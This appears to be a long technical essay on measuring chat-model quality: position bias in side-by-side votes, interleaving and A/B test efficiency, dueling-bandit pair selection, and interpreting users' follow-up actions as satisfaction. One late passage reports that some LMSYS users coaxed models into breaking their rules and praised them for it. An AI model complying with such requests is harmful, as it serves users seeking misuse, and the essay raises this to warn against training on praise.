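| 82% | 1.5 | 59% | 2.9× | 1.7× |
| 86% | 1.8 | 48% | 4.3× | 2.1× |

When the order is random, a mild bias like the one people showed in *PRISM-X* loses very little of the information in the votes. The loss was large in Copilot Arena. Chi and colleagues tested how response length and speed affected their leaderboard, but they fitted the scores without a term for position. If the formula holds and the top completion wins 86% of the time when the two are equally good, their 11,604 votes gave as much information as about 2,700 votes free of position bias. Including position, which they had recorded, would have raised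 this to about 5,600.

Leaving out the correction for position also pushed the scores together. The highest-scoring model, DeepSeek Coder, scored 0.07, and the lowest, GPT-4o mini, scored −0.15. Those scores imply that DeepSeek Coder would win about 55% of comparisons between the two. Correcting for position raises this to about 61%. The correction would probably have changed the order of the models little, but without it the leaderboard understated how much users preferred some models to others.

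### Does position affect some models more than others?

All of this assumes that *b* is the same for every model. Chi and colleagues claimed in their earlier post that it isn't, and gave these acceptance rates for two models:

| Model | On top | At the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 12.8% |

Claude and Gemini did almost equally well in the top position, but Claude did nearly twice as well as Gemini at the bottom. The bottom position seems to have hurt Gemini more.

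The gap at the bottom doesn't establish this, since a better model should win more often from that position. Claude's lead at the bottom is 0.73 in log-odds. If Claude's score were 0.73 higher than Gemini's and the bias were the same for both, the formula would produce exactly the two figures in the right-hand column.

But the same difference in quality should also appear on top. Starting from Gemini's 85%, a lead of 0.73 would put Claude at 92%, but Claude reached only 86.7%, a lead of 0.14. A difference in quality could therefore explain either column alone, but not both.

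A single bias for both models fits the reported figures fairly closely. With the best-fitting scores, the formula gives Claude 88.6% on top and 21.5% at the bottom, and Gemini 83.1% and 14.7%, each about two percentage points off.

Whether chance could explain those two points depends on the number of votes. The post gives a minimum of 1,000 per model but doesn't divide them by position. If each model had 500 votes in each position, a mismatch this large would occur by chance about once in 60 tests, and less often with more votes. However, 833 people cast these votes, and votes from the same person aren't independent. Chi and colleagues also presumably chose this pair for its striking contrast, and nine models make 36 possible pairs, so a one-in-60 result among them wouldn't be very surprising. The two models may also have faced different opponents. The figures are a reason to suspect, but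 not strong evidence, that the bias differs between models.

### When randomization fails

If position affects models differently, randomizing the order no longer keeps it from biasing the result. Suppose two chat models are equally good, but A writes long responses and B writes short ones, and the product shows one response above the other. When A is on top, its response pushes B's off the screen, so the top position adds 2 to A's log-odds of being chosen. When B is on top, users can still see the beginning of A's response, so the top position adds only 1 to B's log-odds.

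A then wins 88% of the time when it is on top and 27% when it is at the bottom, an average of 57%, so B clearly loses even though it is just as good. Random order gives each model the top position equally often, but A wins more often from the top than B does.

Modelling the order doesn't help either. A normal position effect of 1.5 combined with a real quality lead of 0.5 for A would produce the same two percentages. The comparison yields only two numbers, A's win rate in each position, which are enough to estimate one position effect and one quality gap, but not whether the position effect differs between the models. More votes would only make those two numbers more precise. Whether users like long responses for their own sake is a separate question, since that preference would favour A in both positions.

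Speed can bias the choice in a similar way. If a chat product displays text as the models produce it, users may start with whichever response appears first, even if it is on the right. A faster model's responses would then be read first more often in both positions, so randomizing left and right would not cancel the advantage. Copilot Arena addressed this by holding back the faster completion. But users were less likely to accept either completion when the pair took longer. Chi and colleagues therefore chose pairs of models partly for speed, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

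The formula also assumes that every voter weighs both responses. Some may choose the top one without reading the other, and Chang and colleagues found that some of their workers barely read a response. Suppose 64% of voters always take the top response, while the other 36% read both and choose purely on quality. If the responses are equally good, the top one gets the 64% plus half of the 36%, which is again 82%. But only the careful voters respond to quality, so only 36% of the margin remains. The team needs about 7.7 times as many votes if it ignores the order and 4.6 times as many if it models the order, compared with 2.9 and 1.7 when everyone reads both. Both cases can give the top response an 82% share, so a team can't tell from that share alone how many votes it has lost.

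If the same kind of people vote carelessly whichever model is on top, the overall vote still favors the model preferred by people who read both responses, though it reflects only their preferences. Position can distort the result more if the first response affects whether people read the second, as in the cascade model of search. A response that opens with a confident answer may satisfy users before they reach the alternative, while a more cautious one leads them to read on and compare. The confident model then gains more votes from being on top than the cautious one does, even if users who read both responses would prefer the cautious one.

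A team can check for these problems by showing the same pairs in two layouts, such as stacked for some users and side by side for others, with the order randomized in both. If position affects the two models equally, their quality gap in log-odds should be about the same in each layout, even if *b* differs. If the gap shrinks when both responses fit on the screen, that would suggest that part of A's lead came from the display.

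## How much of interleaving's saving in data carries over?

Search companies like interleaving mainly because it needs far less data than an A/B test. A side-by-side comparison of two chat responses also shows one user both systems' output, but it may save less data, because position bias can waste many of the votes and most users who see a pair may never vote. How much of the saving carries over depends on why interleaving needs less data in search.

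### The saving in search

To measure the saving on their three search engines, Chapelle and colleagues needed pairs of rankers where they already knew which ranker was better. On the engine for scientific literature, they created some pairs by deliberately damaging the ranker, for example by swapping results near the top with results from further down. Swapping more results made the ranker worse. On the commercial engines, they used expert judges' ratings to determine which ranker was better.

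They then tried to recover the known order from users' behavior, using interleaving and ten metrics that each describe a single ranker, such as the number of clicks per query, the share of queries without a click, and the time until the first click. An A/B test compares metrics of this kind. Interleaving identified the better ranker, but the ten metrics did not reliably put the rankers in the right order, even when the team had deliberately made some of them worse.

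Interleaving needed roughly 10 to 100 times less data than those metrics to reach the same certainty. With a tenth of the data, a 30-day test would take three days, and with a hundredth it would take about seven hours. Airbnb's engineers report a speed-up of about 50 times, which is within that range.

Chapelle and colleagues also compared interleaving with expert judgment and found that about ten interleaved queries were worth as much as one query whose results an expert had judged. If the expert rates ten results per query, one interleaved search by an ordinary user is worth about as much as one expert rating, and the search engine doesn't have to pay the user for it.

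### Comparing within one user

Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2017), in *Sensitive and Scalable Online Evaluation with Theoretical Guarantees*, attribute interleaving's efficiency to its within-subject design. Users vary in how much they click, and queries vary in whether they have an obvious answer. In an A/B test, one group may by chance get more of the frequent clickers and easy queries, which makes the difference between the rankers harder to detect. In interleaving, the same user reacts to both rankers on the same query, so much of that variation cancels.

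A short calculation shows how much this can save. Suppose that each user's outcome, such as a satisfaction rating, has variance σ². An A/B test with *n* users puts *n*/2 in each group, so the difference between the two averages has variance 4σ²/*n*. Now let all *n* users rate both systems, and let *r* be the correlation between a user's two ratings. The variance of the difference is then 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*n*. The number of users needed is proportional to the variance, so the gain from pairing is

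4 ÷ 2(1 − *r*) = 2 ÷ (1 − *r*)

If the two ratings are unrelated, the gain is 2, because each user counts in both groups. It is 4 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.8. A gain of 100 would require a correlation of 0.98, which is hard to believe for two rankers that differ enough to be worth comparing. The formula also slightly overstates interleaving's gain, since a merged page has room for only about half of each ranker's results. So pairing could plausibly explain the lower end of the range Chapelle and colleagues found, but probably not the upper end.

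An A/B test can recover part of this gain if the operator knows how each user behaved before the experiment and subtracts what that behavior predicts from the outcome. If the earlier behavior correlates 0.5 with the outcome, this adjustment removes a quarter of the variance. The adjustment corrects for differences between people but not for differences between the requests they make during the test.

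### Competing for the same click

Interleaving also makes the two rankers' results compete for clicks. *Theoretical Analysis on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (Iizuka, Morita and Kato, 2023) proves when this helps for an interleaving method simpler than team-draft. For each position, a coin toss decides whether to show ranker A's result for that position or ranker B's. The proof assumes that the two lists have no results in common and that users click according to the examination model.

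Iizuka and colleagues prove that interleaving is no better than an A/B test if the chance that a user looks at a result is the same for both rankers and in both kinds of test, and doesn't depend on how relevant the results are. Under these conditions, the expected difference in clicks and its variance are the same in both kinds of test.

Interleaving does better if satisfied users leave. The proof for this case assumes that a user's chance of looking at a result falls as the average relevance of the better ranker on the page rises. The better ranker, A, therefore gets as many clicks on a merged page as it would on its own. B gets fewer, because some users find what they want among A's results and never reach B's. In an A/B test, B's users see nothing from A, so they keep looking and clicking.

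For a numerical illustration, Iizuka and colleagues set the chance that a user looks at a result to 1 / (α*x* + 1), where *x* is the average relevance of the better ranker on the page and α controls how readily users leave once satisfied. Suppose users would find 60% of A's results relevant and 50% of B's. The table gives the share of results that users click on.

| How readily users leave | A | B on its own page | B on a page with A | Gap in an A/B test | Gap when interleaved |
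|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1 | 37.5% | 33.3% | 31.3% | 4.2 points | 6.3 points |
| α = 10 | 8.6% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 0.24 points | 1.43 points |

When users leave readily, B looks almost as good as A in an A/B test, because most people stop soon after finding one good result, whichever ranker supplied it. On a merged page, the gap between A and B is six times as large. The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so competition alone would cut the data needed by a factor of about 36. With α = 1, the factor is only about 2.3.

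Simulations on nine public collections of queries and judged documents agreed with the proof. When simulated users clicked on relevant results and never stopped early, interleaving made about as many errors as an A/B test, or slightly fewer. When they tended to leave after clicking on something relevant, interleaving made clearly fewer errors.

The proof leaves out the gain from pairing. It adds up the variation in A's clicks and B's clicks as if the two were unrelated, so it doesn't account for the variation that cancels within a user. Its first result therefore means only that competition adds nothing when people read the whole list. Interleaving can still help in that case through pairing.

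### What two responses keep

A side-by-side comparison fully preserves the pairing, since one user judges both responses. But a vote records only which response won, so it doesn't directly show how strongly the user's reactions to the two responses correlate.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence. The more alike two models' responses are, the more of the random variation they should share. This lowers the variance given above, 2σ²(1 − *r*), so votes should be more one-sided for a given gap in quality. The team fitted Bradley–Terry scores to 1.8 million Arena votes and checked whether votes between related models were more one-sided than the scores implied.

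In votes between two versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted from their results against other models, with a 95% interval from 1.20 to 1.76. They were 1.26 times as large for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. These votes date from April 2023 to August 2024, so the models are long out of date. A smaller set from April to July 2025 also gave factors above 1 (1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, in the same order), but it had too few votes to measure each of them well.

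Companies most often need to compare a new version of their model with the old one, and the effect is largest for these comparisons. A factor of 1.37 divides the number of decisive votes needed by 1.37², or about 1.9. But voters also called 44% of comparisons between versions a tie, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Allowing for both, a test of two versions needs about 62% as many votes as a test of two unrelated models with the same gap in their scores. The interval around the factor puts this figure between 37% and 81%. The figure also depends on how one counts ties, since the factor for versions drops to 1.21 in a statistical model that includes all of them.

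Models in a side-by-side chat comparison also compete. Rankers on a search page compete because satisfied users stop clicking, while chat models compete because the interface allows only one winner. If both models write good responses, users in an A/B test may give both a thumbs-up, and the test won't show which is better. In a side-by-side comparison, users have to choose, so they must look for a difference.

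### What two responses lose

Search users click often and without extra effort, whereas voting on responses takes extra effort and happens less often. A page of results can also produce several clicks, each adding evidence. Oosterhuis and de Rijke study multileaving, which extends interleaving to compare any number of rankers at once. In the team-draft version, all the rankers take turns adding results to one page, and a single click can count in favour of one ranker over each of the others. Testing ten rankers two at a time would involve 45 pairs, but multileaving includes all ten on one page of normal length.

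A chat product could show four responses and ask the user to rank them, as *PRISM-X* did. One ranking gives six pairwise preferences, while a vote between two responses gives only one. But the six aren't independent, and the user has to read four responses instead of two.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke also require that a test be "considerate", meaning that the merged page never shows a document above the highest position any ranker would have given it. This protects the user from bad results shown only for the experiment. A pair of chat responses technically meets this condition, since a model would have given each response anyway. But the condition doesn't account for the extra work of reading a second response, because it was designed for search, where a merged page is no longer than an ordinary one.

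Finally, the operator has to generate a second response for each user. Pairing reduces the number of users needed by a factor of 2 / (1 − *r*), but it reduces the number of responses needed by only half that factor. When *r* is 0.8, that means 10 times fewer users but only 5 times fewer responses.

### How many votes a test needs

Suppose a company wants to test whether a new model is better than its current one, using the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The standard formula for the number of observations it needs is 7.84 × variance ÷ difference², where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

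If the new model's true win rate is 52%, it differs from an even split by 0.02. The variance of a vote is about 0.25, so the company needs 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.02², or 4,900 votes.

Now suppose the company runs an A/B test on thumbs-up ratings instead. Users give a thumbs-up to 2% of responses, and the company wants to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. The variance in each group is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Since there are two groups, each needs 7.84 × 2 × 0.0196 ÷ 0.001², or about 307,000 responses, for a total of about 614,000.

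Side-by-side comparison looks over a hundred times better, but 4,900 is the number of votes, and most pairs don't get one.

| Test | User requests | Responses generated |
|---|---|---|
| A/B test on thumbs-up | 614,000 | 614,000 |
| Side-by-side, 10% of pairs get a vote | 49,000 | 98,000 |
| Side-by-side, 1% of pairs get a vote | 490,000 | 980,000 |

The side-by-side test needs about a sixth as many responses as the A/B test when one pair in ten gets a vote, but 1.6 times as many when one in a hundred does. The two tests need the same number of responses at a vote rate of about 1.6%. Copilot Arena, where users cast fewer than three votes per thousand suggestions, was well below that. At three votes per thousand pairs, the company would have to show over 1.6 million pairs, before allowing for votes lost to position bias.

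Even these figures make the side-by-side test look more efficient than it is. Every response in the A/B test goes to a user who was going to get one anyway, so the test needs no extra computing if both models take the same amount to run. Every side-by-side pair includes an extra response to generate and read. The totals also omit an advantage of the side-by-side test, which is that users always get the current model's response as well. In the A/B test, 307,000 requests get only the untested model's response.

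Pairwise comparison becomes more attractive if users give thumbs less often. Users of Meta's assistant gave hearts to about 0.1% of messages. Detecting the same relative change at that rate, from 0.1% to 0.105%, would take about 6.3 million responses per group. Pairwise comparison would take less data than that, even if users voted on only one pair in a hundred. A team therefore needs to compare how often its own users give thumbs and how often they vote on pairs before choosing a test.

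The example also assumes that a 52% win rate and a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the thumbs-up rate reflect the same improvement. They may not, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose that satisfaction follows a normal distribution, and that users give a thumbs-up when it passes a high bar, which happens 2% of the time. Suppose also that users choosing between two responses pick the one that satisfies them more. A rise from 2% to 2.1% then means that average satisfaction rose by 0.02 standard deviations. The resulting win rate depends on *r*, the correlation between a user's satisfaction with the two responses.

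| *r* | Win rate of the better model | Votes needed | Responses generated if 10% of pairs get a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.6% | 60,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 0.8 | 51.3% | 12,000 | 240,000 |
| 0.92 | 52.0% | 4,900 | 98,000 |

Under this model, the 52% in the example requires a correlation of 0.92. At a correlation of 0.8, the saving in responses drops from about sixfold to two-and-a-half-fold, and with no correlation the side-by-side test needs twice as many responses as the A/B test. Other assumptions about when people press the button would give different numbers. A company that has run both kinds of test on past releases can instead check what win rate has usually accompanied a given change in thumbs ratings.

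### Choosing which models to compare

When there are several candidates, a team can also save votes by choosing which pair to show next. Dueling bandit algorithms do this by updating their estimates after every comparison and then picking the pair that should do most to settle which candidate is best. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims proposed this approach for search rankers in 2009. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while playing them. In the dueling version, each play compares two machines and reveals only the winner.

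If the company only wants to compare its new model with the current one, there is only one pair, so the algorithms have no pairs to choose between. They become useful with more candidates. Eight models make 28 pairs, but most of those comparisons are unnecessary if the aim is to find the best model. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) shows that when one model beats all the others, an ideal strategy can concentrate on seven pairs, matching each losing model with the opponent that rules it out at the lowest cost.

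One of their datasets contains Arena votes on eight image generators, the best of which wins at least 60% of the time against each rival. If every comparison costs the same, their formula implies that identifying the best generator with a 5% risk of error takes at least 280 comparisons on average. Adding a ninth generator whose worst loss to any rival was 48% to 52% would raise that minimum by about 2,000. So the algorithms save many comparisons on clearly weaker candidates, but ruling out close ones still takes many, however well the team picks its pairs.

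### Do preferences line up?

Many dueling-bandit algorithms rely on strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 55%, this property means that A beats C in at least 60%, the larger of the two figures. If this always holds, a weak candidate loses most clearly to the best one, so the algorithm can safely test each remaining candidate against the strongest it has found so far.

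Chapelle and colleagues checked seven triples of rankers, and the condition held in all seven. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because some of the triples consisted of a ranker and two damaged versions of it, which differed mainly in how damaged they were. Rankers like these are likely to meet the condition. Two language models, however, can differ in many ways at once. For example, one may be more accurate and the other warmer or briefer.

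The Bradley–Terry model, which is used to turn votes into leaderboards, implies strong stochastic transitivity, because each model has a single score and the gaps between scores add up. Gharat and colleagues found that win rates violated this condition in all four Arena datasets they examined, which covered text, images, vision and web search. Among the image generators, model A beat D 63% of the time and D beat C 52% of the time, but A beat C only 60% of the time, when the condition requires at least 63%.

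In the image and vision datasets, the preferences formed cycles. On vision tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which in turn beat Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these failures may be due to chance, because the check treats the observed win rates as exact. Eight models make 56 triples, and small errors in the win rates would break a strict inequality in some of them. One circle among the image generators depends on win rates of 52%, 52% and 51%. As in the example above, a comparison needs about 4,900 votes to have a good chance of detecting a 52% win rate.

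The pattern that Bakshi and colleagues found is stronger evidence, since it comes from 2,650 pairs of models and is far larger than chance would produce. It also shows how strong stochastic transitivity can fail without any circle of preferences. Suppose a company's new model scores 0.20 higher than its old one, and the old one scores 0.02 higher than a rival from another company. Bradley–Terry predicts log-odds of 0.22 for the new model against the rival, a win rate of 55.5%. It predicts log-odds of 0.20 for the new model against the old one, but multiplying that by 1.37 gives 0.274, a win rate of 56.8%. The new model then beats the old one more often than it beats the rival, although the rival has the lowest score of the three.

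This hardly matters when the goal is to rank models. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. It matters more for an algorithm that uses the size of the margins to decide what to test. Such an algorithm can instead rely on the weaker assumption that some model beats each of the others more than half the time. Gharat and colleagues found such a model in all four datasets, and in three more they checked.

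Their own algorithm needs only that assumption. On the web-search data, it found the best model at about a ninth of the cost of an algorithm that explores first and then verifies its guess. On the text data, it cost less than a third as much as an algorithm that eliminates candidates in rounds. Taking the models' prices into account saved only 2% to 6% compared with the same method ignoring prices.

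These tests were simulations based on human votes, with no live users. The researchers used the votes to set a fixed win rate for each pair, then drew results at random. Every simulated comparison therefore produced a vote, and none depended on which response came first. "Cost" here also means the price of running the models, but users' patience may matter more for a chat product that gets few votes.

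### Choosing pairs for training

Training a reward model also takes many comparisons, and the developer picks the prompts as well as the two responses to show for each. Active selection means choosing the comparisons that should improve the model most, instead of choosing at random.

The largest claimed saving comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma language models using a reward model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and used those estimates to help choose which comparisons to collect. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched conventional training on 200,000. They expect a million labels to match conventional training on a billion, but this thousandfold saving is an extrapolation.

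*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It tests active selection in online direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Actively selecting pairs brought little or no benefit over choosing them at random. The paper's explanation is that modern models start out good enough, and produce varied enough responses, that random pairs are already informative. The experiments covered only one selection strategy and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

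Different baselines could partly explain why the two results differ. Asghari and colleagues compared their method with offline training on a fixed set of labels. Their method updates both models as new choices arrive, and it includes other changes besides guided exploration. The random baseline in *Random Is Hard to Beat* already learned online. Much of the tenfold saving could therefore come from collecting feedback on the current model's responses, and less from how the pairs are chosen. Separating the two effects would require testing the DeepMind method with random pairs and everything else unchanged.

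A pair of responses that is useful for finding the best response may also be a poor one for training. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares dueling-bandit methods, which look for the best response to each prompt, with methods that look for two responses of clearly different quality. The second approach assumes that a model learns from the difference between the responses, however good or bad both are. An evaluation team has the opposite interest, since it learns nothing new from comparing a very good response with a very bad one.

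It matters who supplies the votes, and in *Random Is Hard to Beat* the judges were other models, including GPT-5. Model judges answer every question without tiring, and developers can show them any pair, but their preferences aren't necessarily consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that language models' own choices violated strong stochastic transitivity in every combination of model and dataset tested, and that random noise around one fixed order could not explain the violations. Those tests included moral dilemmas, so they don't show how models judge chat responses. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) did test how models judge responses, and found circular preferences more often when the position of the responses affected the judge more.

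With real users, the developer controls much less. They can choose which two responses to show, but the prompt has to be one that a user has just typed, and that user may not vote. If users vote on one pair in a hundred, collecting even 20,000 labels means showing two million pairs.

Users' votes are also noisy, which reduces the benefit of choosing pairs well. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which proposes its own selection method, warns that different methods should perform about equally on very noisy data. Votes comparing two good models are likely to be that noisy. If the better model wins 52% of the votes, the other 48% go to the worse one, and no selection rule can predict which votes those will be.

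## Can what a user does after a response be read as satisfaction?

Most users who see two responses never vote, but they all do something next, such as copying a sentence, asking again or closing the window. The operator can log these actions without interrupting anyone. However, pleased and disappointed users often do the same thing, so the actions don't reliably show satisfaction, meaning the user's own judgment that the response met the need behind the request. If they did, the shortage of votes would matter much less. Search engineers had the same trouble interpreting behaviour long before chat assistants existed.

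### Leaving without a click

Someone who searches for "weather New York" and clicks on nothing may have found the results useless, or may have read the forecast at the top of the page. Search engineers generally counted queries without a click as failures. In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) gave the name "good abandonment" to leaving without a click because the results page answered the question.

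The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 abandoned queries from the company's logs in the United States, Japan and China. They called a query abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They couldn't tell from the logs what the users wanted, so they judged whether an ideal results page could have answered each query. In the United States, they thought it could have answered 54.8% of abandoned queries on phones and 31.8% of those on computers. The lowest figure was 19.0%, for computers in Japan.

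These figures are upper bounds. When Li and colleagues looked at the pages Google had returned, they found a clear or possible answer for about 70% of the answerable queries on phones and 56% on computers, but no user confirmed any of these judgments.

Good abandonment also affects interleaving. If ranker A supplies a result whose extract answers the question, the user leaves without clicking and A gets no credit. The outcome looks the same as when both rankers fail. Random order can't fix this, because the result's position didn't cause the missing click.

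*Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016) reports a study in which 60 people did short tasks on a phone, such as converting a measurement or finding a sports score, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after each. They clicked on nothing after 576 of their 607 queries, yet gave 194 of the 274 tasks (71%) a rating of 4 or 5. This confirms that people who click on nothing can be satisfied, but it doesn't show how common such good abandonment is in ordinary searching, because the researchers chose tasks that a results page could answer.

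The team then tried to use reading times and finger movements to distinguish the two kinds of abandonment. Time spent on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction. More swiping was weakly associated with lower satisfaction, with correlations of about −0.1. A classifier that combined many such signals was 75% accurate. Always guessing "dissatisfied" would have been right at least 55% of the time in their data, so the signals helped, but the classifier still made many errors.

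### Time on the clicked page

When a user does click, the length of the visit is also evidence of whether they were satisfied. A searcher who returns to the results after five seconds has probably opened the wrong page, so search engineers often count a click as satisfied if the user stays for at least 30 seconds.

Researchers have compared such signals with users' own ratings. Fox, Karnawat and colleagues, in *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, logged people's searches through a modified browser and found a strong association between their behaviour and their ratings of whole sessions. *Explicit In Situ User Feedback for Web Search Results* tested the time threshold on a large commercial search engine by asking users for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when they clicked on a result and then returned with the browser's back button. The dividing line between negative and positive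 ratings was 87 seconds on the clicked page, nearly three times the usual 30.

The usual rule would therefore count a one-minute visit as a success, although users' ratings implied a threshold of 87 seconds. But users were asked for a rating only when they came back. Those who found the answer and closed the browser were never asked, so the 87-second threshold may not suit such visits. Williams and colleagues also note that the typical length of satisfied and dissatisfied visits varies with a page's topic and complexity. Someone looking for a phone number, for example, can spend minutes on a bad page when they would have found it in seconds on a good one.

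A chat assistant could log how long a user spends on a response before doing something else, instead of timing visits to a separate page. This measure would be ambiguous in the same way, since a long pause could mean that the user is reading carefully, is confused, or has left to try the advice. Response length would also distort the comparison between models, because longer responses take longer to read.

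### When worse results raised Bing's numbers

Misreading behaviour can make a product look better as it gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group very poor results. In that group, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

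The bug caused both increases. Users who didn't find what they wanted had to search again. They also clicked on more advertisements, which looked more relevant next to the bad results. Bing's leaders wanted to increase the company's share of all searches and its revenue, so the broken version looked like a success on two of their main measures. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earning more at first and then losing customers to its competitors.

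They explain the conflict by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 100 users each have four sessions a month with two queries per session, or 800 queries in total. A bug that forces users to repeat some searches raises queries per session to 2.2 and the total to 880. If frustrated users later cut back to 3.5 sessions a month, the total falls to 770, below the original 800, but an experiment that ends before then shows only the rise to 880.

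A fall in queries per session is ambiguous too, because users may be finishing faster or giving up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. This kind of ambiguity also helps explain why measures such as clicks per query failed to rank search systems reliably in Chapelle and colleagues' tests.

The equivalent measure for a chat assistant is messages per conversation. If a user asks why their bread won't rise and the assistant misunderstands, the user has to send a correction, which raises the count. A good answer can also raise it by prompting further questions, such as which flour to buy next.

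### The same actions in chat

Each of the usual chat signals has at least two plausible readings:

| What the user does | If satisfied | If dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a follow-up message | The answer helped and raised a new question | The answer left out something the user needed |
| Rephrases the request | The answer showed them how to ask for something more specific | The assistant misunderstood the first version |
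| Regenerates the response | They liked it and want a second option | They reject it and want a replacement |
| Copies text | They are going to use it | They are checking it elsewhere or showing someone the mistake |
| Edits the text | The draft was good enough to finish | The draft needed extensive repair |
| Says nothing more | The problem is solved | They have given up |
| Returns the next day | They trust the assistant with a new task | Yesterday's advice failed and they are trying again |

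An ambiguous signal can still be useful if satisfied users produce it much more often than dissatisfied ones. Suppose that 70% of an assistant's users are satisfied, and that 80% of the satisfied users and 60% of the dissatisfied ones leave without sending another message. Then 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 56% + 18% = 74% of all users leave silently. Of these, 56 / 74, or 76%, are satisfied, which is only slightly more than the 70% of all users who are satisfied.

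If satisfaction dropped from 70% to 60%, the share of silent endings would fall only from 74% to 72%. If satisfaction instead stayed at 70% but a new model ended every response with an offer of more help, some satisfied users would accept. Only 70% of satisfied users would then leave silently, and silent endings would fall to 67%. An operator who took silence for satisfaction would judge this harmless change worse than a real ten-point drop in satisfaction.

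### What users write next

A follow-up message such as "That's wrong, I'm using fresh yeast" is much easier to interpret than silence. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi tested whether such messages could improve a model. They used two public collections of conversations. LMSYS came from Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, and WildChat came from a service that offered free access to GPT models in return for the logs. The users were real, but the assistants were mostly models from 2023, which made more mistakes for users to complain about than later models do.

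The team used GPT-4o mini to look for messages that showed dissatisfaction, including rephrased requests, corrections and questions about missing information. The same model then rewrote the response that had drawn the complaint, once with access to the complaint and once with only the original request. The team trained two small models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, on 20,000 rewritten responses of each kind. A control group of rewrites came from random conversations.

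GPT-4 scored the trained models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up. WildBench's questions are longer and more complex, and the team used 500 of them. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

| Rewritten responses used for training | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
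| Random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Complaints, rewritten without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Complaints, rewritten after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training data, the one that used the content of complaints gave the best scores on the short questions and the worst on the complex ones. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before training. Training on complaints from the LMSYS logs again lowered both models' WildBench scores, and only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench's requests are already clear. Training a model to guess users' unstated wishes may make it worse at following explicit instructions.

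The complaints were also hard to find. When the researchers checked GPT-4o mini against their own labels for whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Mistaken labels may therefore explain some of the disappointing result, even if the complaints were informative.

In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality, and many came from users who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it when it did. Those users may well have been satisfied, but training the model to earn more of their praise would teach it to comply with harmful requests.

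Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) dispute the conclusion that complaints are a poor signal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they argue that complaints are useful but that model judges overlook the improvements they produce. They planted errors in good responses to 500 difficult requests. In one example, they removed the condition that limited a database command to deleting inactive accounts. They then asked two models to improve the damaged responses, with and without a simulated user's explanation of how to fix the error.

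The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, went from 42.7% to 77.9%. On a smaller sample, just being told that the response was wrong added about 3 points for the larger model and 10 for the smaller. A thumbs-down gives roughly the same information, so ratings without an explanation may be somewhat useful for repairing responses.

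A repeat of the test used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The larger model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without, and the smaller one in 53% with feedback and 26% without. But a language model judged whether each new response had addressed the complaint, and only one of the two versions had been written with access to it, so part of that version's advantage was built into the test. The result shows that the complaint gave the model some information about what the user wanted, but the users never saw the new responses and so never said whether they liked them better.

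A comparison with human labels gives further reason to doubt the real-data result. Agreement between the model's decisions and the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also took the cases where only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which version was better without showing it the complaint. For planted errors, it chose the corrected response 54.6% of the time when the larger model had written both versions and 80.9% when the smaller model had. For real complaints, it did so 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. The results for planted errors are more convincing, because the low agreement with human labels makes the figures for real complaints hard to interpret. Some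 of the supposed corrections may not have fixed the problem.

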